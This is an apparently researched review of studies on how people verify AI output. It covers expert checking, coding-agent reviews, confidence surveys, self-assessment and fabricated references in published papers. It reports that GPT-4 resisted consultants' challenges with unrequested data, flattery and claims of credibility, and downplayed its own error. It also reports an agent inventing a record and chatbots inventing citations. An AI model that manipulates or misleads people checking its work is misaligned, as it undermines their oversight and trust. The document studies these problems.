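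Experts may have an answer in mind before they consult the AI. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, gave users of a business software platform timed tests on the platform, with an AI assistant to help. Experts mainly used the assistant to check what they already believed, while novices and intermediate users relied on it to learn. Novices also asked more questions, often copying the wording of the test. The researchers report that experts were more likely to recognize and ignore the assistant's hallucinations, but give no counts.

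Experts averaged 68% and novices 49% on questions where they used the standard version of the assistant. Experts probably knew more of the answers anyway, so this gap does not measure error detection. The analysis covers only 13 people, four of them experts, and leaves out three experts who never used the assistant. The researchers had also removed test questions that one researcher could not answer correctly with the assistant's help, which probably left fewer hallucinations to catch.

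### Asking the AI to defend its answer

Gu and colleagues did not let participants ask the AI follow-up questions. In a normal chat, questioning the answer is the easiest way to check it, and the consultants in the BCG experiment could do this. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues analyzed the consultants' chat logs in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025). Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that when 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's recommendation of a clothing brand, its replies argued more forcefully for the original answer.

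When a consultant challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 usually responded first with more statistics supporting it, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes as flooding users with data and analyses they had not requested. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. For instance, a reply might acknowledge an error but present it as minor.

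*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) counts 244 consultants, the number who had GPT-4 for this case. The 72 are probably those who challenged GPT-4. If so, about 70% never questioned its answer in the chat, although they may have checked the files themselves.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the research used GPT-4 from 2023. This is a fair objection because newer models may respond differently to a challenge. He also doubts that the case had a correct answer, but that is hard to sustain because the designers built the case around one right brand and 84% of the consultants without AI chose it. Another limitation is that the logs show what GPT-4 wrote but not whether its arguments changed anyone's mind. To test this, researchers would have to vary its replies at random and compare the consultants' decisions.

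Questioning the AI would be a poor check even without any persuasion. GPT-4's mistake concerned the interviews, not its arithmetic, so a consultant who asked for more evidence could receive accurate figures unrelated to the mistake. The reply also came from the same model, in a conversation that already contained the wrong answer.

A check is useful only if its result depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose 70% of an AI's answers are right, and when challenged it stands by 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If it defends an answer, the user's estimate that the answer is right should rise from 70% to only 71%. If a colleague working from the original files would confirm 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, the colleague's agreement should raise the estimate from 70% to 93%. Challenging an AI that always gives in is no more informative than challenging one that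 never does, because it abandons its right answers too.

According to Walsh, the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI "judge agents" to criticize the output. A second model may help, but it can miss the same errors as the first. Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to propose grades for their participants' notebooks, with a rubric that described label leakage. Human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the item about leakage, which the model sometimes missed.

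### Checking a long chain of actions

When an agent does the work, the user often sees only the result of a long series of decisions. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it completes all 20 correctly only 82% of the time. An early mistake can also distort the later steps without making the final result look wrong, as happened when the agent invented its own record of resignations. The reviewer then has to retrace work they neither did nor followed.

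For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had checked too little. One contrasted copying answers from a chatbot with using coding agents, which correct their own work and return a finished product. Another rarely looked at what the agent was doing unless something didn't work. Several described approving actions or asking for fixes without thinking about the content, so a long exchange with an agent did not prove that the user had reviewed its work carefully.

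The researchers then had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of its code contained planted errors that the automatic tests did not detect. Participants fixed these errors in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The share rose with self-rated Python skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The results suggest that subject knowledge helped more than experience with the tool, but the percentages are uncertain because only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

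Participants went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but their extra checks were often too general to help, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to "check" the code. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Across all tasks, participants produced evidence that revealed the error in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not realize what it meant.

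In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed an error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they caught the error, compared with 5.8 when they missed it. Each task involved a single function, so Dissanayake and colleagues did not measure how well people check hundreds of linked actions. Checking those would probably be harder, because the reviewer must first work out which step to test.

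A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a task with an obvious failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11, although that figure comes from six people.

People may also misjudge how closely they supervise an agent. Before the session run by Ma and colleagues, 7 of the 12 novices described a more active role than they then took, and none described a less active one. They were asked about their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the difference.

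## Surveys of confidence in AI and critical thinking

Surveys reach many more people than think-aloud studies and can cover real work instead of a set task. But they record only what people remember and choose to report about their checking, which may make their checking look better than it is. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. About 72% were under 35, and their jobs ranged from programming and design to office administration. Almost all (97%) used ChatGPT, in versions that predate the paper's publication in April 2025.

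Each participant described three times they had used AI for work, if possible one to create something, one to find or process information and one to get advice. The researchers removed vague and duplicate answers, which left 936 examples.

### What counted as critical thinking

Lee and colleagues took their definition of critical thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning goals into six levels: recalling facts, understanding, applying, analyzing, synthesizing and evaluating. People find it hard to observe their own thinking, so the researchers asked about actions that show it. Participants first saw examples, such as checking the tone of an AI-written email or the accuracy of a piece of code. Then, for each of their own tasks, they answered yes or no when asked if they had thought critically, and explained why. They also rated whether each of the six activities took more or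 less effort with AI than without it.

This definition of critical thinking is much broader than error detection. Some participants counted writing a better prompt, and one described rewriting website text that was dull rather than wrong. A "yes" to having thought critically therefore shows that a participant felt engaged in the task, but not that they looked for mistakes.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output.

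### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the examples, or 59%. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each factor was related to the odds that a participant reported critical thinking, with the other factors held constant. The p-values in the table are adjusted for the many relationships they tested.

| Factor | Change in the odds of reported critical thinking | p-value |
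|---|---|---|
| One more point of confidence in the AI | −50% | < 0.001 |
| One more point of confidence in doing the task oneself | +30% | 0.026 |
| One more point of confidence in evaluating the output | +36% | 0.046 |
| A stronger general habit of reflecting on work (by one standard deviation) | +68% | < 0.001 |

For a worker with a 59% chance of answering "yes", one more point of confidence in the AI would lower that chance to 42%, and one more point of confidence in doing the task would raise it to 65%. Age, gender and type of task made no significant difference, and neither did general trust in AI once the analysis included confidence in the AI for the task.

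These results could reflect sensible decisions about when a check is worth the effort, rather than carelessness caused by trust. People who are confident in the AI have less reason to check because they think an error is unlikely, while people who are confident in their own evaluation have more reason to check because they think they would find one. Whether they checked the right amount depends on how often the AI was wrong. The researchers did not grade any of its output, so the survey does not show how often that was or how many errors people caught.

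Cause and effect could also run in either direction. Confidence may reduce checking, but someone who has checked twenty summaries and found no errors has good reason to become confident, and someone who never checks may become confident because they haven't noticed any errors. Routine tasks might also both inspire confidence in the AI and require little thought, and the analysis controlled for only three broad types of task.

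Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causes, but they suggest that building workers' domain expertise, and the self-confidence that comes with it, might improve critical thinking. The survey measured self-confidence but did not test skill, so the confident workers may have been experts or may have overestimated their ability.

### From producing work to verifying it

Participants mostly reported that AI saved them mental effort. Five of the six activities each took less effort with AI in 69% to 79% of examples, but evaluation did in only 55%. Evaluation took more effort with AI in 16% of examples, compared with 4% or 5% for each of the other activities.

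Lee and colleagues use participants' comments to identify three shifts in where people put their effort: from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into their own work, and from doing a task to overseeing it, which the researchers call stewardship. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws reported that it tended to make up information to support whatever point he was making, so he spent valuable time verifying it. A nurse compared an AI-written pamphlet for diabetes patients with the hospital's own guidelines. Karen Feigh, whom Wilkins quotes, similarly describes the burden of verification as the mental effort of regaining authority over work that someone has partly handed over but is still responsible for.

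The survey ran only once, so the shift is based on participants' memories of how they worked before. The saving in effort is also ambiguous, because participants may have thought just as carefully with the AI's help or may have thought less. The researchers add that some participants seemed to confuse an easier task with easier critical thinking.

More participants mentioned saving effort when finding information (111) than spending extra effort when verifying it (56). These numbers come from open-ended comments, so they leave out people who verified their results but did not write about it.

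When participants explained why they had not thought critically, 83 mentioned trust in the AI or reliance on it, 55 called the task trivial and 44 lacked time. One sales representative had a daily quota to meet and used AI to save time. A marketer left verification to colleagues elsewhere on the team, which fails if those colleagues assume the marketer has already done it. Another 58 participants had difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, in some cases because they did not know the subject. Domain expertise would help most directly with this last problem, but would do little for the sales representative, who was short of time.

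### Checking among the general public

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The researchers work at Google, which sells AI products, and at the Ad Council Research Institute. Their sample matched the US population in age, gender, race and ethnicity, region and income. They collected the answers in May 2025 and published the results in September 2026, so the answers reflect experience with older models. About 63% of respondents used generative AI at least rarely, and 46% used it for work.

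Seventy percent of respondents said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does. An open-ended question about whether, why and how people check AI results drew 890 usable answers. Three quarters of these respondents said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

Respondents meant different things by "checking." A quarter described comparing the results with other sources, usually through a search engine, and a few asked a second AI tool or a human expert. Others just read the answer to see if anything seemed off. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this approach fails when errors are hard to notice. It also depends on domain expertise, because a person needs some knowledge of the subject to find a wrong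 answer suspicious.

Those who did not check mostly said that they trusted the AI, that their tasks were unimportant, or that checking would waste the time they had saved. Some had checked at first but stopped after a run of good answers.

In the same survey, people who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had 2.64 times the odds of saying that it makes mistakes often or very often, compared with people who were unfamiliar with it (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 4.48). This estimate adjusts for how much people used AI and how they felt about it. The researchers describe the very familiar group as 2.64 times more likely to give that answer, but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood. For example, if 20% of unfamiliar people gave the answer, about 40% of otherwise similar people who were very familiar with AI would, which is twice as many. Being very concerned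 about AI had a stronger association with the answer (odds ratio 4.55), while using AI had no association.

People who were very familiar with AI also had 2.34 times the odds of placing high trust in its results, though this estimate is less certain. The two findings are compatible, since a person can believe that AI often makes mistakes and still trust most of its answers. Knowing that AI makes mistakes in general is not enough to identify which answer is wrong.

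Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the parts of possible warning messages that they liked or disliked. People marked "Verify the results" favorably four times as often as unfavorably, and "AI can make mistakes" 1.5 times as often. But popularity is a poor guide to whether a message works. In Skitka's flight simulation, displaying the word "Verify" next to the aid's advice made no difference to students' errors.

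### Headlines about workers who do not check

Business media regularly report much more alarming results. Cawley (2026), in the TechRadar article *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*, reports the claim that "barely any" workers verify what AI tells them. By contrast, O'Bannon (2026), in *Workplace Trust in AI*, reports that 97% of workers still put human judgment first, and Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) similarly reports that nearly all workers rely on human judgment before they turn to technology. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, because a person can form a view, ask an AI and then accept its answer unchecked.

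Such results depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 13% of people said they always check AI output and 75% said they check it at least sometimes, so either figure could be reported as the share who check. Lockey and Gillespie found that 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output without evaluating it. That finding is compatible with the 75% figure, because if both applied to the same people, at least 41% of them would check on some occasions and not on others.

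Companies that commission surveys may also have something to sell. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey by WalkMe, whose software helps employees use workplace technology. The survey found that employees had largely stopped pretending to be AI experts. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, suggested that this reflected unearned confidence. The company could have used the opposite finding to promote its software too.

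Even a neutral, carefully worded survey would be weak evidence of how people verify AI output. People may say they check because they know they should, or they may forget the quick checks they make while reading. Their answers also don't show whether a check would have found an error.

### AI users who overestimate their scores

Experiments can compare how well people think they did with how well they actually did. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The problems require no legal knowledge. Participants had to consult GPT-4o at least once for each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they had solved. The second study added a group without AI and promised extra money for accurate estimates.

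| Group | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Actual errors | Errors implied by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with GPT-4o | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with GPT-4o | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 6.4 |

People with GPT-4o scored higher than people without it, but slightly lower than GPT-4o alone, which averaged 13.65. Both groups overestimated their scores by about four points, so AI raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount. Aalto University's press release on the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the overestimation to AI, but the second study does not support that claim.

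The overestimate may still matter more for AI users. In the second study, they were aware of fewer than half of their errors, compared with about six in ten for people working alone. People who expect fewer errors have less reason to recheck their work.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. In the first study, their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.43 if the ratings for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. The figure was 61% in the group without AI, so people were already poor at sensing which of their answers were wrong, and AI did not noticeably make this worse.

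In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test, and every group underestimated its scores by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 points. The groups with and without AI did not differ significantly. Predicting a test score differs from judging finished work, but the result is another reason not to treat overconfidence as a fixed effect of AI.

### AI literacy and self-assessment

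Fernandes and colleagues also had AI users rate their own knowledge of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding did not score higher, but they overestimated their scores more (correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second). In the second study, their confidence was also a slightly worse guide to which of their answers were right (a correlation of −0.21), though the first study found no significant relationship.

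These effects are small. A correlation of 0.2 means technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated themselves. The researchers also warn that the literacy scores are self-reported. People who overrate their test results may also overrate their knowledge of AI, in which case the correlation would reflect a general tendency to overrate oneself and not an effect of AI literacy.

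According to Aalto University, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, thinks the result means that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. That is plausible, since knowing how a language model works does not help anyone solve a logic problem. But the study did not include any teaching about AI, so it cannot show what a course would do. A later section covers the effects of courses.

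People's response to AI advice can also depend on how much experience they have with AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Automation bias was highest among those with a little more background and leveled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited ability overrate themselves.

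The survey by Kelley and colleagues shows signs of a similar curve. People who were "a little" familiar with generative AI were no more likely than unfamiliar people to say that it often makes mistakes, but those who were somewhat or very familiar were more likely to say so. Neither study followed people as they learned, so those with the most AI background may have differed in education or occupation from the start. Comparing AI users with non-users would miss such a curve, because it would group beginners with people who know the tools well.

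### Longer explanations, more confidence

The confidence that Lee and colleagues asked about may depend partly on how an answer is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now long out of date. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, they rated a right answer above a wrong one only 59% or 60% of the time. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users normally don't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

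In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones were about a quarter to a third as long. Others gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure." Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, length raised the criterion for flagging an error and left discernment unchanged. Because the researchers controlled the length, this is evidence of cause and effect, which a survey of confidence cannot provide.

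People were also less confident when the AI's wording expressed doubt, and their judgments improved when the researchers selected only the cases in which that doubt matched the model's own probabilities. But better judgments did not lead to better answers, because participants could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

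Steyvers and colleagues also compared people who expected to answer more than half the questions on a topic correctly with people who expected to do worse. With GPT-3.5, the more confident group rated right answers above wrong ones 60% of the time and the less confident group 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for PaLM 2 were similar. The participants were members of the public, so the comparison does not test domain expertise, but it gives reason for caution about using self-confidence as a substitute for expertise. Workers in Lee and colleagues' survey who were confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking, but people who feel knowledgeable are not necessarily better at recognizing a wrong answer.

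## Fabricated references in peer-reviewed papers

Specialists review manuscripts for journals and academic conferences before publication, so an error in a published paper has usually got past experts. Long before AI could write a manuscript, medical editors tested such reviewers and found that, on average, they missed most of the flaws planted in papers. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a review commented on an average of two weaknesses, or about 25%. Ten years later, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the same journal three papers, each with nine major methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

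Neither experiment included laypeople, who might well have found fewer errors. But the typical reviewer missed most of the errors, even though they were of a kind that reviewers are supposed to look for.

A simple search can expose a fabricated reference, which cites a work that does not exist, but few reviewers look up titles. Fabricated references are the only AI error in published research that people have counted on a large scale.

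### What the audits counted

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a Canadian company that detects AI-generated text, found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with its software and having staff confirm each suspected case. The references appeared in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned, and three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

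GPTZero sells its checking tool, so it benefits from alarming results, but *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), a separate audit, found more cases. Russinovich and colleagues built a free program called RefChecker, which looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it cannot find. They ran it on papers from three AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) and the computer security conference USENIX Security. In 2025, about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably fabricated, whereas GPTZero's 1.1% includes papers with only one. The audit's rate may be higher partly because it counted "likely" cases and included real works with badly wrong author lists.

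Software alone produces many false alarms. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences and their workshops. Their program flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference it could not match, but manual checks confirmed a fabricated reference in only 295. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a program failed to verify 939 of 5,514 citations in AI survey papers. Only about 48 had no plausible match, and most of the others were real works whose details the program had extracted badly.

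In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references in computing education papers that seemed to list the wrong authors. In 229 cases, the error was only in the publisher's digital library copy of the reference. After repeated manual searches, they confirmed 17 fabricated references in the 2026 proceedings of the field's main US conference, up from 3 the year before.

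### Two audits of the same archive

The two largest audits cover PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, but their results differ widely. For the first, published as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined about 2.5 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Each reference had an identifying number that pointed to a database record. The researchers' system compared the cited title with the title in that record, filtered out harmless differences, and searched four databases for any works whose titles still did not match.

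The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references checked. (Some reports give 4,406, apparently by swapping two digits.) In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026.

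In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review. They measured the share of references that they could not match to any known work, without labelling individual references as fabricated. This share was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, a rise they attribute to AI. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

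By this estimate, PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. Zhao and colleagues sampled PubMed Central papers with about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit's figure for the end of 2025 was 51 per 10,000 papers.

Missing identifiers probably explain much of this difference. Practical Neurology notes that the *Lancet* audit left out references without PubMed identifiers. An invented work has no identifier, so it could enter the audit only if an author or a publisher's software had attached another paper's identifier to it. The audit excluded about 29 million references, or 23% of the total. If all the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimate were in that group, they would make up about 1.2% of it, which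 is plausible. The *Lancet* team also found that 91% of its flags were right but did not measure how many fabricated references it missed, so its total is best treated as a minimum.

The higher estimate could be too high if authors now cite more reports and other works that databases do not cover. It could also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers in Google Scholar cited it.

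| Audit | Papers | Share of papers affected | Share of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, analyzed by Ansari | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% | – |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | about 5%, with two or more | usually below 1% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-processing conferences, 2025 | 2.6% | – |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% | – |
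| *Lancet* audit | PubMed Central, 2025 | 0.2% | – |
| *Lancet* audit | PubMed Central, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four collections, August 2025 | – | 0.2% to 1.9% |

The percentage of references that are fabricated is easy to confuse with the percentage of papers that contain one. If 0.3% of references were fabricated and they were scattered at random, 11% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one. The real share is lower because some papers contain several.

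### How much review removes

An audit of published papers counts only the fabricated references that reviewers missed. To calculate a catch rate, researchers also need the submitted manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues came close to such a comparison by checking 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references against their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

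At most about 15% therefore disappeared before publication, roughly half the rate at which the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers caught planted errors. Reviewers may have caught only some of that 15%, since authors, copy editors and software can also remove references. But the comparison leaves out rejected manuscripts. If a reviewer noticed an invented source and recommended rejection, these figures would not include that catch unless another journal published the paper.

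Preprint servers also screen submissions, though less thoroughly. Among 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the rate of fabricated references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references still passed moderation.

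More selective journals do not have far fewer fabricated references, except at the very top. The rate was markedly lower in the tenth of journals with the greatest scientific impact and markedly higher in the lowest tenth, but it showed no consistent trend in between. High reviewer scores do not guarantee that a paper's references are real either. Ansari reports that GPTZero found more than 50 fabricated references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, including papers that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10. Russinovich and colleagues found likely fabrications even in award-winning papers.

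### Who makes the errors

Authors who cite nonexistent works tend to have published less. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and period. They counted how many papers the last-named author, who in many fields is the senior member of the team, had published by the end of 2022. Last-named authors whose papers contained unmatched references had 27% fewer earlier publications in PubMed Central, 62% fewer on arXiv and 73% fewer on SSRN. Fabricated references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team.

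Experienced authors may be better at spotting an invented title in their own field, but they may also just take fewer references from AI. Suppose new authors take ten references per paper from a chatbot and established authors take four. If both groups overlook the same share of the invented ones, the new authors will publish two and a half times as many per paper. Heavier use of AI is plausible because by 2025 these authors had caught up with their peers in papers per year. Large teams have more people who might read the reference list.

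Some authors may not have been trying to avoid errors. According to CIDRAP, the *Lancet* team saw patterns typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. For example, two people were core coauthors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, which together had 15 fabricated references. But most cases look more like carelessness, since 91% of the affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references.

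### Experts who were caught out

The *Lancet* audit began with a mistake by its lead author, Topaz. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview by 林 (2026) for a Chinese business newspaper, Topaz recalled using an AI chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz, who studies AI in health care, checked the citations because chatbots invent sources. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned a reference that Topaz's checks had missed. The chatbot had inserted it, and the cited work did not exist.

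Topaz missed the fabricated reference despite having domain expertise, AI experience and a specific reason for distrust. It is unclear from the interview how this happened. The chatbot may have added the reference during a late revision, after Topaz had checked the list. The editor may have caught it because they were reading a finished text for the first time.

Journal editors have also included fabricated references in their own papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page includes a report on an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal, in which at least nine of 31 references were nonexistent or had the wrong journal or authors. A paper in *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* that criticized websites where readers comment on published research cited a nonexistent article attributed to Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, which reports on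 errors and fraud in science. The paper's last author was the journal's editor-in-chief, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025).

These cases show that experts make such mistakes too, but they cannot show how often, since they came to light partly because they are embarrassing. The NeurIPS papers are further evidence that experts make these mistakes, because many of their authors and reviewers study the kind of system that invents references.

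### Should reviewers have noticed?

A defender of peer review can object that nobody asks reviewers to look up references. Reviewers judge whether the methods are sound and the results are new, and they trust authors to cite real works. If so, a fabricated reference that reviewers miss is evidence of a gap in the procedure, but only weak evidence about their expertise.

Much of the evidence supports this objection. According to the *Lancet* letter, as quoted by CIDRAP, about one in four references in medical journals has some kind of error, which would be unlikely if reviewers routinely checked them. Some of the fabricated references at NeurIPS were so crude that a lack of knowledge cannot explain why reviewers missed them. One listed its authors as John Smith and Jane Doe, and another as "Firstname Lastname". The reviewers had probably not read those parts of the list.

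Checking by hand would also be a poor use of an expert's time. Papers in the audit by Sakai and colleagues had about 42 references on average. If four reviewers each spent a minute per reference, they would together spend almost three hours on each paper, repeating the same searches. RefChecker costs about four cents per paper, so it could scan all the papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 for a little over $200. Someone would still have to examine the references it flagged. Among papers in which Sakai and colleagues' program flagged one reference, only 5% had a fabricated one, compared with 61% of those in which it flagged four.

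The objection is weaker when the invented works are central to a paper's subject. The *Lancet* audit found a 2025 article on surgical techniques for urinary diversion in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the narrow topic, carried the names of real urologists and were supposedly only a year or two old. A reviewer who followed that literature closely might have wondered why so much of it was unfamiliar. Sakai and colleagues believe that only people whose expertise closely matches the cited work are likely to notice a fabricated reference unaided. If they are right, general standing in a discipline would help little, but nobody has tested this by planting such references in manuscripts for close and distant specialists.

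Familiarity with a field might make a false reference more convincing, because a specialist may recognize the supposed author's name and not check the reference, while a newcomer wouldn't have that reason to trust it. When Zhao and colleagues could link the names in fabricated references to real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications than the ones named in comparable real references.

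Following a link isn't always enough to catch a fabricated reference either. In about a third of the NeurIPS cases, Ansari identified a real link or identifier attached to the wrong work as a main or secondary feature. A reader who followed the link would find a genuine paper and might not compare the titles. Searching for the title can also mislead, because Google Scholar may list an invented work as its own entry once a published paper cites it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries.

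### What journals do about it

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the *Lancet* team completed its audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis returns manuscripts to their authors if they contain suspicious references, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of them. PLOS was considering automatic checks across all its journals.

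*The Lancet* runs automatic checks on new submissions. Its deputy editor, Sabine Kleinert, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journal rejects papers with fabricated references, even after initially accepting them. Kleinert added that current tools cannot always recognize very realistic fabrications, so editors look up any reference that seems doubtful.

Editors disagree about what to do when a published paper contains a fabricated reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former medical journal editors, want journals to retract any such paper, partly because this would push authors to check their references. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would decide based on how much the paper's results depend on the reference. Topaz agrees, and considers a correction fairer when one or two incidental references are false.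 Retraction would give authors a stronger incentive to check, but it would also remove sound results from the literature because of a minor lapse.

Corrections can be slow even when the error is public. The false reference to Oransky appeared in November 2025 and Springer Nature soon flagged the paper, but the journal had not updated it a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

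### Errors in the substance of papers

Fabricated references can be counted as likely AI errors because authors rarely invent a title by accident. When a published paper contains a wrong formula or a misread result, a reader usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI made the error.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as faulty derivations and miscalculations, in 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. The system flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. Human experts examined 316 flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. The system also found 60% of 90 errors that the researchers planted in their own papers. If both rates hold generally, the true average is about 6.5 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but the system flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in 31% of the NeurIPS papers.

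The number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. AI-written text may have contributed, but the study cannot show that it did. The field also grew enormously over those years, and authors and reviewers had less time for each paper. The number also rose when Bianchi and colleagues examined only the first ten pages, so longer appendices do not fully explain the increase.

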